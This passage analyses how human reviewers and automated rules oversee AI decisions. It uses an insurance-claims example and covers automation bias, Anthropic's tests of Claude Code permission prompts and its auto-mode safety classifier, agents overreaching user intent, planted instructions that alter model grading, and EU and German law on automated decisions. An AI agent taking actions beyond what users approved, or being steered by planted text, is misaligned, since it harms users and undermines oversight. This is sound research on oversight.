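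When claims wait for review, customers bear the harm of the delay. After ten weeks the backlog is 8,000 claims, which would take the whole team another ten weeks to clear. Reviewing the most valuable claims first reduces the average harm from waiting, but a claim near the bottom of the ranking may wait forever as higher-ranked ones keep arriving, unless the rule sets a deadline and a default action.

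Overflow cases can instead go to the next-best reviewer or back to the model. A model trained jointly with its deferral rule is a poor fallback for the cases it was trained to defer, so Alves and colleagues train the two separately.

Paying claims automatically after a deadline makes the insurer bear the cost of having too few reviewers. If people learn about the deadline, some may save false claims for the week after a storm, so the insurer may want to exclude large claims. For ordinary claims, though, the policy gives the insurer a useful incentive to review on time, because paying all 800 overflow claims loses about 93,000 a week, while reviewing them would cost 24,000. An insurer that makes customers wait instead saves the 24,000 and records no loss until those customers complain or leave.

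## What human review adds in practice

The formulas for thresholds and deferral use a reviewer error rate, such as 5 percent. That rate may not hold once a reviewer sees the model's answer, has just approved fifty other cases, and receives only the claims that were hard for the model. Experiments suggest that each of these conditions can make people much less accurate, sometimes so much that a review isn't worth its fee.

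### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without real scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. The clearest experimental estimate in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. With each image came a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was the output of a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

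| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these images wrong. The exact figures may not carry over to a clinic, because the product was imaginary and nearly a third of its later suggestions were wrong. A real product that makes fewer errors might give users even less reason to doubt it.

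Warning reviewers that a system is unreliable doesn't reliably stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice despite such a warning. It also describes a pathology assistant that improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. An assistant can therefore raise average accuracy while making people worse at catching its mistakes, even though catching them is the reviewer's main purpose in an action rule.

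### When errors are rare

Suppose the insurer asked its adjusters to confirm all 7,000 automatic payments in the sample week, of which 210 went to bad claims. An adjuster would see about 32 good claims for every bad one. One who approved every claim without reading it would be right 97 percent of the time and finish sooner than those who read them, and the insurer might never notice.

Coding agents create similar conditions. These are language models that write and run software on a user's computer, and many ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Since most commands are probably safe, this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic needed prompts that a careful person would certainly reject.

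In one experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor worked in a purpose-built environment, knowing only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a plainly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. Testers stopped the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent.

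Anthropic's counts also show how much the two overlapped:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers would have added almost nothing as a second check. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

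Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length. Fatigue or habit can explain the testers' decline, but not why they missed so many dangerous commands early on.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6 percent to other kinds of review. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The trial covered one kind of task, and every planted command was plainly dangerous, whereas an adjuster's mistakes are usually subtler. Anthropic also didn't report a false-alarm rate for the trial, which makes the classifier's catch rate hard to judge, because a classifier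 that blocked everything would have caught every planted command.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a model judged that 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

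Reviewers did much better than Anthropic's testers in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these overreaching actions. The day was short and the prompts described each action in plain language, which may explain the difference.

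For a second group, a model screened the 18 actions first, allowing eight and passing ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked those seven 53.9 percent of the time, so cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 brought no visible improvement. With 34 people in the first group and 44 in the second, the study can't rule out a small effect in either direction. Some participants may also have approved an action because they wanted it, as a traveller might want the lounge pass.

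A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that reviewed each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that came back to them. Yan added people to this group after the original random assignment, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

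### How Claude Code divides the work

Claude Code's auto mode is an action rule in which the person comes last. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it works roughly as follows:

1. The user's own rules apply first. They can allow an action, forbid it, or require that a person approve it.
2. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder usually goes ahead without a check.
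3. The classifier, a separate model, judges nearly everything else. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower pass reconsiders only what the first one flagged.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product goes back to asking the person.

Adding the second pass blocks fewer harmless actions but lets more unwanted ones through. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's own staff, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, while the two together blocked 0.4 percent. But on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, adding the second pass raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had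 agreed to it. A careful person might do better here, because users know what they agreed to. Anthropic says auto mode is not a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

Sending a blocked action back to the agent reserves human review for cases where the agent is stuck. The insurer can't copy this step directly, because a claimant can't replace a claim for a stolen bicycle with a safer one. But it could ask for the missing receipt before involving an adjuster.

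Rejection rates also depend on what people are asked to approve. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they are shown, but only 3 percent of single permission prompts. A plan describes what the agent intends to do before work starts, which gives the user something to disagree with, while a prompt often shows one technical command out of dozens. Closer review of plans may explain only part of the gap, because more plans than commands may deserve rejection, and a user may reject a harmless plan simply because a different approach would be better. Still, the gap is a reason to ask people about a few large decisions instead of many small ones.

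### Reviewers get the hardest cases

A deferral rule sends people the cases that are difficult for the model, and these are often difficult for people too. Reviewers' accuracy on ordinary cases therefore overstates their accuracy on deferred cases.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied human review of deferred cases using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Reviewers had to say whether a photograph contained an animal. On a balanced set of ordinary images, individual volunteers were right about 96 percent of the time and the model about 97 percent. The researchers chose thresholds that deferred only about 1 percent of images, then showed 80 of the deferred images to 198 people recruited online. When they were told nothing about the model, these people were right 58.4 percent of the time, not far above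 the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Part of the drop from 96 to 58 percent has other causes. The volunteers and the online participants were different people, and the correct answer was the volunteers' consensus, which included their own labels. The 80 images were also specially selected, and the model was right on exactly half of them, compared with 57.7 percent of all deferred images.

People tended to make mistakes on the same images as the model. When participants didn't see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3 percent of the images the model got right and 50.5 percent of those it got wrong. If the same rates held for all the deferred images, people would be right on about 60 percent of them, only about 2 points better than the model.

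The insurer can make this mistake with its 5 percent figure. Suppose adjusters err on 2 percent of easy claims and 14 percent of hard ones, and a quarter of all claims are hard. Their error rate over all claims is then 5 percent. But if only hard claims reach them, the relevant rate is 14 percent, and the expected loss from a review becomes

$$30+0.14\,[\,500p+1500(1-p)\,]=240-140p.$$

At the higher error rate, reviewing the bicycle claim, with p at 0.30, has an expected loss of 198, compared with 150 for paying it immediately. At an error rate of 5 percent, review was the cheaper choice. The higher rate also narrows the review band from 0.19–0.96 to about 0.38–0.93. To avoid setting the band too wide, the insurer has to measure its adjusters' error rate on claims from inside the band.

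### What reviewers should see

Bondi and colleagues also tested what to tell people about a deferred image. Each participant saw some images with the model's prediction, some with a note that the model had deferred, some with both and some with neither. The figures for images shown with the prediction follow approximately from the averages that the researchers report:

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
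|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred a case improved their accuracy, perhaps because it prompted them to look harder. Showing them the model's prediction reduced their accuracy, because wrong predictions lowered it more than right ones raised it. With no mention of deferral, a right prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People relied on the prediction most when they were unsure of their own answer, which is common on deferred cases.

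The size of these two effects determines when a prediction is worth showing. If a right prediction adds g points, a wrong one subtracts h, and the model is right on a share a of the cases shown, the prediction helps when

$$a\,g>(1-a)\,h,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad a>\frac{h}{g+h}.$$

Based on Bondi and colleagues' figures, the model has to be right on at least 63 percent of the images for its prediction not to hurt. It was right on 50 percent of the images they selected, so the prediction was bound to hurt. On the natural mix of deferred images, where the model was right 57.7 percent of the time, the prediction would still hurt, but by less than a percentage point.

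A 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, supports the opposite conclusion. Participants interpreted X-ray images, then saw the AI's yes-or-no decision and a heatmap of the areas behind it, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. By the same formula, this feedback helps if the AI is right on more than about 26 percent of images. For students, who lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the threshold is about 42 percent. The Swedish breast-screening trial is also encouraging, though it tested more than the display of AI output.

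These results can all be right. The radiography images had not been set aside by a model as doubtful, and the participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have limited the damage from wrong advice. A model is usually right on ordinary cases but much less often on the ones it defers, so showing its answer can help a radiologist who reads every image and mislead one who reads only the deferred images. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for every dataset or level of expertise. Two experts who reviewed the Serengeti images also did better when they knew that the model had deferred, but the other effects differed slightly.

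The insurer could reasonably start by telling adjusters that the model rated the claim doubtful, having them record a decision, and only then showing them the score. It can test alternatives by changing the display for a random half of the claims.

Human review also depends on what the reviewer is told about the case. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving coding agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had switched to approving everything automatically, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A short, routine-looking command can run a script the user hasn't seen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools make an action's consequences clearer and show whether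 the user can reverse it. An adjuster likewise needs to know that confirming "refuse" on a fire claim will leave a family without money for repairs, and how hard that would be to put right.

### What the law counts as review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

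The GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection regulators have said that an organisation can't avoid this rule by having somebody routinely apply the machine's output. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA judgment that a score can itself count as the decision if others rely on it heavily.

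The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. It defines a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in making it. It allows more such decisions than the GDPR, as long as people receive information about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, has long distinguished active involvement from a token gesture. Its test is whether a person reviews the decision before it takes effect and has discretion to alter it.

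Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses.

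These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A model that sorts bicycle and house-fire claims probably falls outside Annex III, whose insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

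These rules all govern the conditions of human review, but none sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Anthropic's testers seemed to have real discretion, since they saw each command before it would have run and could reject it, but they missed more than 86 percent of the dangerous ones. The AI Act's reference to staying aware of automation bias is especially weak protection, because clinicians have followed a system's wrong advice even after being warned that it was unreliable.

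### Green's criticism and the replies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems. An agency can point to its human reviewers instead of fixing or abandoning the algorithm, and front-line staff may take the blame for the algorithm's mistakes. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify the choice and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should have a say.

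The insurer could easily end up in this position. In the sample week it automatically refused 500 claims, 25 of them valid. Suppose it responds to complaints by having an adjuster confirm every refusal with the model's recommendation on the screen, and the adjusters catch 13.6 percent of the wrong ones, the same rate as Anthropic's testers. They would correct three or four wrong refusals a week. The other 21 or 22 valid claims would still be refused, even though the letters could truthfully say that a person had checked the decision. The reviews would cost 15,000 and prevent about 5,100 in losses.

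Green's criticism is stronger against a rule that merely requires a reviewer than against review that an organisation has designed and measured. By the insurer's figures, having adjusters confirm refusals pays for itself if they catch at least 40 percent of the wrong ones and never overturn a correct one. The testers caught a much smaller share, so the question is how to raise the catch rate to that level.

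One response is to ask for fewer, better-chosen reviews. The decline from 17 to 5 percent over a session supports this, but the initial 17 percent and Yan's second group suggest that reducing the number alone won't do much. The remaining reviews have to be ones where the reviewer has information the model doesn't have, such as what the shop said about the receipt.

A second reply is to give reviewers authority to overturn the model, as the regulators already demand. Formal authority isn't enough, since the testers had it. An adjuster has less authority in practice if overturning the model takes a page of writing while agreeing takes one click, or if the quota is 40 claims an hour. The insurer should require the same effort for either answer.

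The third reply is to measure reviewers with planted test cases, as Anthropic's trial did. The insurer would take valid claims with known outcomes, attach a wrong recommendation to refuse them, and mix them into the queue. It would intercept the adjusters' decisions so that no customer received a letter. If adjusters caught 20 of 30 errors, the insurer could be confident that they catch more than 40 percent in similar cases, because a team with a true rate of 40 percent would have well under a 1 percent chance of catching at least 20. At 30 per review, the test would cost 900.

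Planted cases can mislead if they are too easy, because adjusters who catch obvious mistakes may still miss subtle ones. The insurer should base planted cases on errors that customers' appeals have exposed. Planting also raises the share of wrong recommendations in the queue, which may change how adjusters judge. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the same concern about software that fills a radiologist's list with high-risk images, which may unconsciously shift the radiologist's threshold for suspecting cancer. The insurer should therefore also count how often adjusters overturn correct refusals. If they overturned 2 percent of the 475 correct refusals, at a cost of 500 each, the break-even catch rate would rise from 40 to about 53 percent.

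If the adjusters still fall short with fewer claims, better information and real authority, the insurer shouldn't keep the review just for reassurance. It would do better to raise the threshold for refusing claims, or to stop refusing them automatically and have adjusters investigate the doubtful ones from scratch, without a recommendation.

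## Keeping the action rule separate from the model

An insurer whose adjusters miss too many wrongful refusals may want to raise its refusal threshold the same day. A manager can do that if the threshold is stored in an editable file, but if the model learned in training which claims to refuse and which to hand over to adjusters, the insurer has to retrain it.

### Score, rule and log

In the separated design, the model produces only a score. A rule outside the model, with its own version number, holds the thresholds, exceptions and fallbacks. A log stores the score and the rule version for every case. With the thresholds for perfect reviewers, the insurer's rule might look like this, with the first matching row deciding the action:

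| Row | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No score, or a model version the rule doesn't list | Review |
| 2 | Claim above 20,000, or a home the family can't live in | Review by a senior adjuster |
| 3 | Claim unlike past claims | Review |
| 4 | Score below 0.06 | Pay |
| 5 | Score above 0.98 | Refuse |
| 6 | Anything else | Review |
| Fallback | Review unfinished after 14 days | A named manager decides |

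The bicycle claim, with a score of 0.30, matches none of the first five rows, so row 6 applies. The log records the data the model received, the model version, the score, the rule version, the row and the action.

Lenders have worked this way for decades. A credit bureau calculates a score, and each lender chooses its own cutoff. The insurer's rule is a decision table, a format that lists conditions beside actions and that programmers have used since the late 1950s. Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Decision Models*, apply the same logic to software incidents, which they grade from 0 to 3. Confirmed data loss gets a 3 whatever else is true, and the later steps apply only if no data were lost.

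*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) applies the design to software agents. A decision model scores each command an agent proposes against every rule the user has switched on, such as "permanently deletes data". Ordinary code then combines the scores and allows the command, blocks it or asks the user.

*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) presents EvaluatorDPT, a model that reads a short text and gives probabilities for YES (enough support to act), NO (enough support to reject) and TBD (neither). The operator keeps a threshold for each answer outside the model's weights, and can adjust these thresholds to send more cases to TBD without retraining.

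The model classified 82.6 percent of 44,597 test cases correctly. Most of these cases came from public collections of sentence pairs, in which one sentence supports the other, contradicts it or leaves it open. Chandrasekaran didn't compare the separated design with a model that had the rule built in, so the classifier's accuracy isn't evidence that separation helps.

The threshold rule printed in the paper is also faulty because it returns the most probable answer if any of the three probabilities reaches its own threshold, even if that answer's probability does not. Suppose an operator requires 0.9 for YES but only 0.3 for TBD, hoping to catch more doubtful cases. A case with YES at 0.60, NO at 0.05 and TBD at 0.35 passes because TBD reaches its threshold, and the system then returns YES, despite the operator's 0.9 requirement. The rule should compare the most probable answer with that answer's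 own threshold. Because the rule is one line outside the weights, a reader can find the mistake by reading it, and an operator can correct it without changing the model.

### The case for separation

The argument has five premises, and none of them is that separation makes the model more accurate.

Costs and capacity change faster than models do. When the insurer's review capacity was 800 claims a week instead of 1,600, the best review band shrank from 0.06–0.98 to 0.20–0.933. The chance that a given claim was bad hadn't changed, so the model's scores didn't need to change either. Retraining the model could take weeks, and the insurer would have to do it again when the missing adjusters came back.

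Accountable people should decide which errors to accept. An insurer can learn from past claims that 2 percent of claims scoring 0.98 are valid, but not how many valid claims it may refuse. Some inputs to that decision are facts, such as the cost of handling an appeal, but how much weight to give a family's hardship is a judgment that somebody should have to answer for. Moving the threshold into a file doesn't by itself make anyone accountable. Whoever can edit the file can change who gets refused, so it needs a named owner.

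One model can serve several uses, each with its own rule. The insurer could use the same score to pick 50 claims a week for its fraud investigators and to estimate how much money to set aside for payments. But a score calibrated on household claims may be badly wrong on commercial ones. Chandrasekaran describes EvaluatorDPT's interface as suitable for any domain but says that each new domain needs its own calibration and validation.

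Anyone with the log can replay a past decision without running the old model. If the bicycle's owner complains about the delay, for example, applying the old rule to the score of 0.30 gives the same action. *Brain API* (2026), which proposes a similar separation for AI agents, also requires the system to produce a new record when a changed policy leads to a different decision. Replay shows why a score of 0.30 led to a review, but not why the claim received that score.

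An operator can tighten the rule within minutes. Suppose the insurer learns that its model misreads a bank's new statement format and scores honest customers above 0.98. Removing row 5 immediately stops every automatic refusal, but it also sends about 400 more claims a week to adjusters, which is half the capacity of the smaller team.

An operator can loosen the rule as quickly as tighten it, but loosening is more dangerous. In *AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* (2026), every new rule goes through tests, a trial on historical cases and a release to a small share of traffic before it takes full effect. That is right for a change that automates more, but a change that only sends more claims to people can reasonably go live before these checks.

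The argument depends mostly on the second and fifth premises. The others matter a great deal to some organisations but hardly at all to one with a single stable use. A written rule can still be a bad one. In *Trace2Policy* (2026), a language model distilled 62 rules from records of expert decisions on appeals. Five models following the first version of the rules chose the right action 69.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.3 percent without any rules.

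### What a trained-in rule can do better

A small model trained to account for the deferral rule can do better than one trained without it, because it can leave to adjusters the claims they judge well. Keeping the rule separate from the model loses some of that gain.

Whether the loss matters depends on how often costs and staffing change. Suppose a jointly trained model saves the insurer 5,000 a week while its cost and staffing assumptions are current, and loses 10,000 a week when they are out of date. If retraining takes three weeks, each change costs 30,000, which takes six weeks of savings to recover. Joint training therefore saves money only if changes are more than nine weeks apart.

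An insurer can partly combine the designs. Some jointly trained models separately estimate the right answer and the adjuster's chance of being right, and an outside rule can compare these estimates using current costs. But the insurer can't safely move the threshold to automate claims that the model learned little about in training because adjusters used to handle them.

Beno makes a related trade-off by using a general decision model, which a classifier trained on a task's own labelled data can outperform. It does so because users of its policy engine can write a new rule at any time, and no labelled data exist for a new rule.

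The other advantage of training concerns the "undecided" answer. Take two claims that a pay-or-refuse model scores at exactly 0.5. One has two repair estimates that contradict each other. The other is for a lost ring, and the customer left the description blank. A model with a third answer might give them these probabilities:

| Claim | Pay | Refuse | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting estimates | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
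| Blank description | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The objection is correct on this point, because no threshold on the original score can separate the two claims, even though the first needs an adjuster and the second needs a letter to the customer.

Chandrasekaran's evidence for giving the model a third answer, TBD, is weaker than it appears. Forcing EvaluatorDPT to answer only YES or NO cut its F1, averaged over the three answers, from 0.83 to 0.49. But almost a third of the test cases were TBD, which the forced version could never get right. Even if it classified every true YES and NO case correctly, it would score at most 0.56. A fairer comparison would be with a separately trained two-answer model that has a reject threshold, which Chandrasekaran leaves to future work.

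A learned "undecided" class doesn't require a built-in rule, however, because the insurer can set a threshold on it as on any other output. EvaluatorDPT's results suggest that an "undecided" class and a threshold work well together, since withholding the least confident 10 percent of its answers raised the average F1 on the rest to 0.86.

If annotators mark a claim "undecided" whenever the company would currently send it to an adjuster, the model learns the company's policy from the labels. "Undecided" should mean that the file doesn't contain enough evidence to settle the claim. Even then, the label depends on a standard of proof, because someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. EvaluatorDPT has this problem because it defines YES as enough support to act. Its training data mostly record whether one sentence follows from another, and an insurer may want more proof than that before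 refusing a claim, or less before paying one.

### When a new model meets an old rule

The most practical objection is that a threshold has meaning only for the model it was set on. Suppose version 1 of the insurer's model puts 400 claims a week above 0.98, and 4 of those refusals are wrong. The insurer installs version 2, which is more accurate overall, and leaves the rule alone:

| | Claims above 0.98 | Wrong refusals | Error rate | Weekly loss |
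|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 400 | 4 | 1% | 6,000 |
| Version 2 | 700 | 28 | 4% | 42,000 |

The rule is the same, but seven times as many customers with valid claims are refused. If scores above 0.98 were calibrated, at most 2 percent of the 700 refusals would be wrong, or about 14. Chance would produce 28 wrong refusals less than once in a thousand weeks, so version 2's scores are too high in that range.

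Real model changes have similar effects, in both directions. An extra round of training on 323 hard examples left EvaluatorDPT's average F1 almost unchanged at 0.825, but with the confidence threshold kept at 0.85, the error rate fell from 5.58 to 4.85 percent. A team that tracked only F1 would have missed this improvement, and would also have missed a rise in the error rate.

Changing the wording of a rule can matter as much as changing the model. Beno tested decision models on 23 rules with a fixed threshold of 0.5. When each rule had only a one-sentence definition, the model Jev raised at least one false alarm on 30.6 percent of harmless actions. Adding examples and counterexamples to the definitions cut this to 4.8 percent, and Jev also caught more of the hazards. Moving the general instructions from every question to the top of the request, without rewording them, changed the share of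 hazards that models caught by between -11.1 and +6.7 points, though the runs took place on different dates and some of the change may be ordinary variation. One vendor retired its model before the study ended, which forced users of that model to switch.

The best reply is a score contract, a written statement of what the rule may assume about the score. For the insurer it would cover:

- **The event.** The score is the probability that a full investigation would conclude in favour of refusal.
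- **The cases and the moment.** It applies to household claims, using what the insurer knows on the day of filing.
- **The accuracy.** In each range the rule uses, the share of bad claims matches the scores within a stated margin, on a recent sample of a stated size.
- **Failure.** If the model can't score a claim, it returns no score. It never returns 0, which would trigger payment.
- **Changes.** A new model, a new prompt or a new setting counts as a new version, and the rule rejects scores from versions it doesn't list.

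Specifying a data format is not enough because, as Zhang and Qi point out, a well-formed answer can still be wrong. Software that checks only for a number between 0 and 1 would accept every score from version 2.

Naming the event that a score refers to keeps people from reading it as the probability of a different event. *From extraction to action* (Filcik, 2026) describes a large insurer that used Microsoft's document software to choose which extracted values people should check. A confidence of 0.98 means that the software probably read an invoice total correctly, not that the claim is valid. Microsoft reports that the insurer's review burden fell by nearly half, and credits calibration on representative documents rather than any single threshold. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it doesn't separate the effect of calibration from that of better document sorting.

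Under the contract, the insurer runs version 2 alongside version 1, investigates a sample of claims, and recalibrates the new scores before the rule uses any of them. To show with 95 percent confidence that at most 2 percent of refusals above 0.98 are wrong, it must investigate 149 claims in that range and find no mistakes. The threshold can then stay at 0.98.

Recalibration doesn't fully answer the objection, because the rule depends on the model in other ways. If the insurer uses version 2 to settle most of the easy claims automatically, adjusters get harder claims and make more mistakes, which narrows the best review band. A new model can also change the number of claims in the band. Separation lets the insurer change the rule without changing the model, but keeping the same rule with a new model is never quite safe. The insurer has to remeasure its reviewers' accuracy and workload along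 with the score.

### Rules that no score may override

Some limits should hold even when the contract fails. Rows 1 to 3 of the insurer's table are applied before any threshold, so the system can't refuse a family whose house has burned down, even at a score of 0.999. *AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* arranges its rules in three layers, with legal constraints first, internal policies next and the model's score last. A match in the legal layer overrides the model.

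That design also has a weakness. When false alarms rise, its operators may adjust the model's threshold and how closely a name must match a sanctions list entry, but not the legal rules themselves. Requiring a closer match lets more names through, which weakens the legal layer without editing it. A hard rule is reliable only if its inputs are. Claim amounts and policy dates are suitable inputs, but a second model's opinion is not. Row 3 of the insurer's table is therefore less reliable than rows 1 and 2, because "unlike past claims" depends on a distance threshold that somebody has to choose.

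An organisation could instead write the limits into the model's instructions. Models follow simple limits well. Zhang and Qi gave eleven model configurations the text of their incident policy, and each graded at least 48 of 50 cases correctly. But they also tested a separate set of 35 questions, along with versions that had altered characters or planted instructions. Jev answered all 35 originals correctly but only 26 of the altered versions, though two configurations of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol got every altered question right. A claimant who writes "already approved by head office" on the form might change a model's score, but can't affect a separate rule that checks whether a claim for 25,000 exceeds a limit of 20,000.

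### When the score is the decision

A company that supplies scores can also use this separation to disclaim responsibility for decisions. The German credit bureau SCHUFA scored a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its methods in broad terms, withheld the weights as a trade secret, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

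The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) rejected that division of labour in case C-634/21. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application. The Court held that when a lender draws strongly on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the credit bureau would have made no decision and the bank generally wouldn't know how the bureau had reached the score.

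The ruling depends on what lenders do with the score. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog found it less clear that a score can count as a decision, and noted that the Court relied on the German court's description of lenders' practice. Later cases have mostly depended on lenders' practice and on how much a bureau must explain.

According to the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF, the Dun & Bradstreet case of February 2025 arose after a phone company refused a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit rating. The Court of Justice held that trade secrecy doesn't exempt a bureau from disclosing information to a court or regulator, which must then weigh the interests on both sides.

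datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, reports an Austrian case from September 2025 that shows how the law can split the two halves of a separated system. An energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it about a minute later, on the strength of a score from the bureau KSV1870. The regulator found that no person had taken part. It accepted that the supplier needed automated screening to enter into contracts, though it reprimanded the supplier for explaining too little. The bureau had no contract with the customer, no legal authorisation and no consent, so the regulator barred it from scoring that customer for automated decisions without consent. In the same month, Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company 492,000 euros for failing to explain automatic refusals of credit card applications properly.

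Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered SCHUFA's scores again on 21 October 2026. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, explains that the court treated the calculation of a score as a decision, but held that it significantly affects a person only if a third party relies on it decisively. Because applicants can rarely see how a bank reaches its decisions, the court eased their burden of proof. An applicant need only show that the credit bureau sent a score to a company and that the company made an adverse decision at around the same time. The bureau must then rebut the presumption that its score was decisive, and it can't do so merely by pointing out that banks are legally required to assess credit for themselves.

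SCHUFA formally won all four appeals, and the cases went back to a court in Dresden. But the judges rejected its general claim that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). These rulings do not ban scoring. The Munich appeal court had said that the GDPR requires a case-by-case balance of interests, not a general prohibition (OLG München, 2025).

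Keeping the rule in a separate file with its own version number is no defence for the insurer if the score determines the outcome. This would be clear from the insurer's log, where every ordinary claim scored above 0.98 ends in refusal. The score may be decisive even in the review band if adjusters nearly always refuse claims scored at 0.9. If the insurer bought the model from a vendor that calculates the scores itself, the vendor might also count as a decision-maker.

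The objection rules out using the separation to divide responsibility, but the separation is still useful. An applicant who is owed an explanation needs to know both how the score arose and what the company did with it, and a separate rule makes the second part easy to explain. The insurer can also adopt a hard rule against refusing a claim on its score alone, though the rule has legal value only if adjusters then decide on other evidence, such as the call to the bicycle shop.

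### Where each design is stronger

A separate action rule suits organisations whose costs, staffing or legal duties change often, and those that buy a model they can't retrain. It is also better when a wrong decision can seriously harm someone, because a named person can then set the limits and stop the automation quickly. It works poorly without people to maintain it. An insurer that updates its model every month but never checks the old thresholds could do worse than one that retrains the model and rule together.

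Joint training works better when a small model has one stable use, the group of reviewers is fixed, and many cases have both human answers and correct ones. A camera that sorts wildlife photographs for the same few volunteers nearly meets these conditions. An error in when it defers to them results in a mislabelled photograph, and the team can retrain it at the end of the season.

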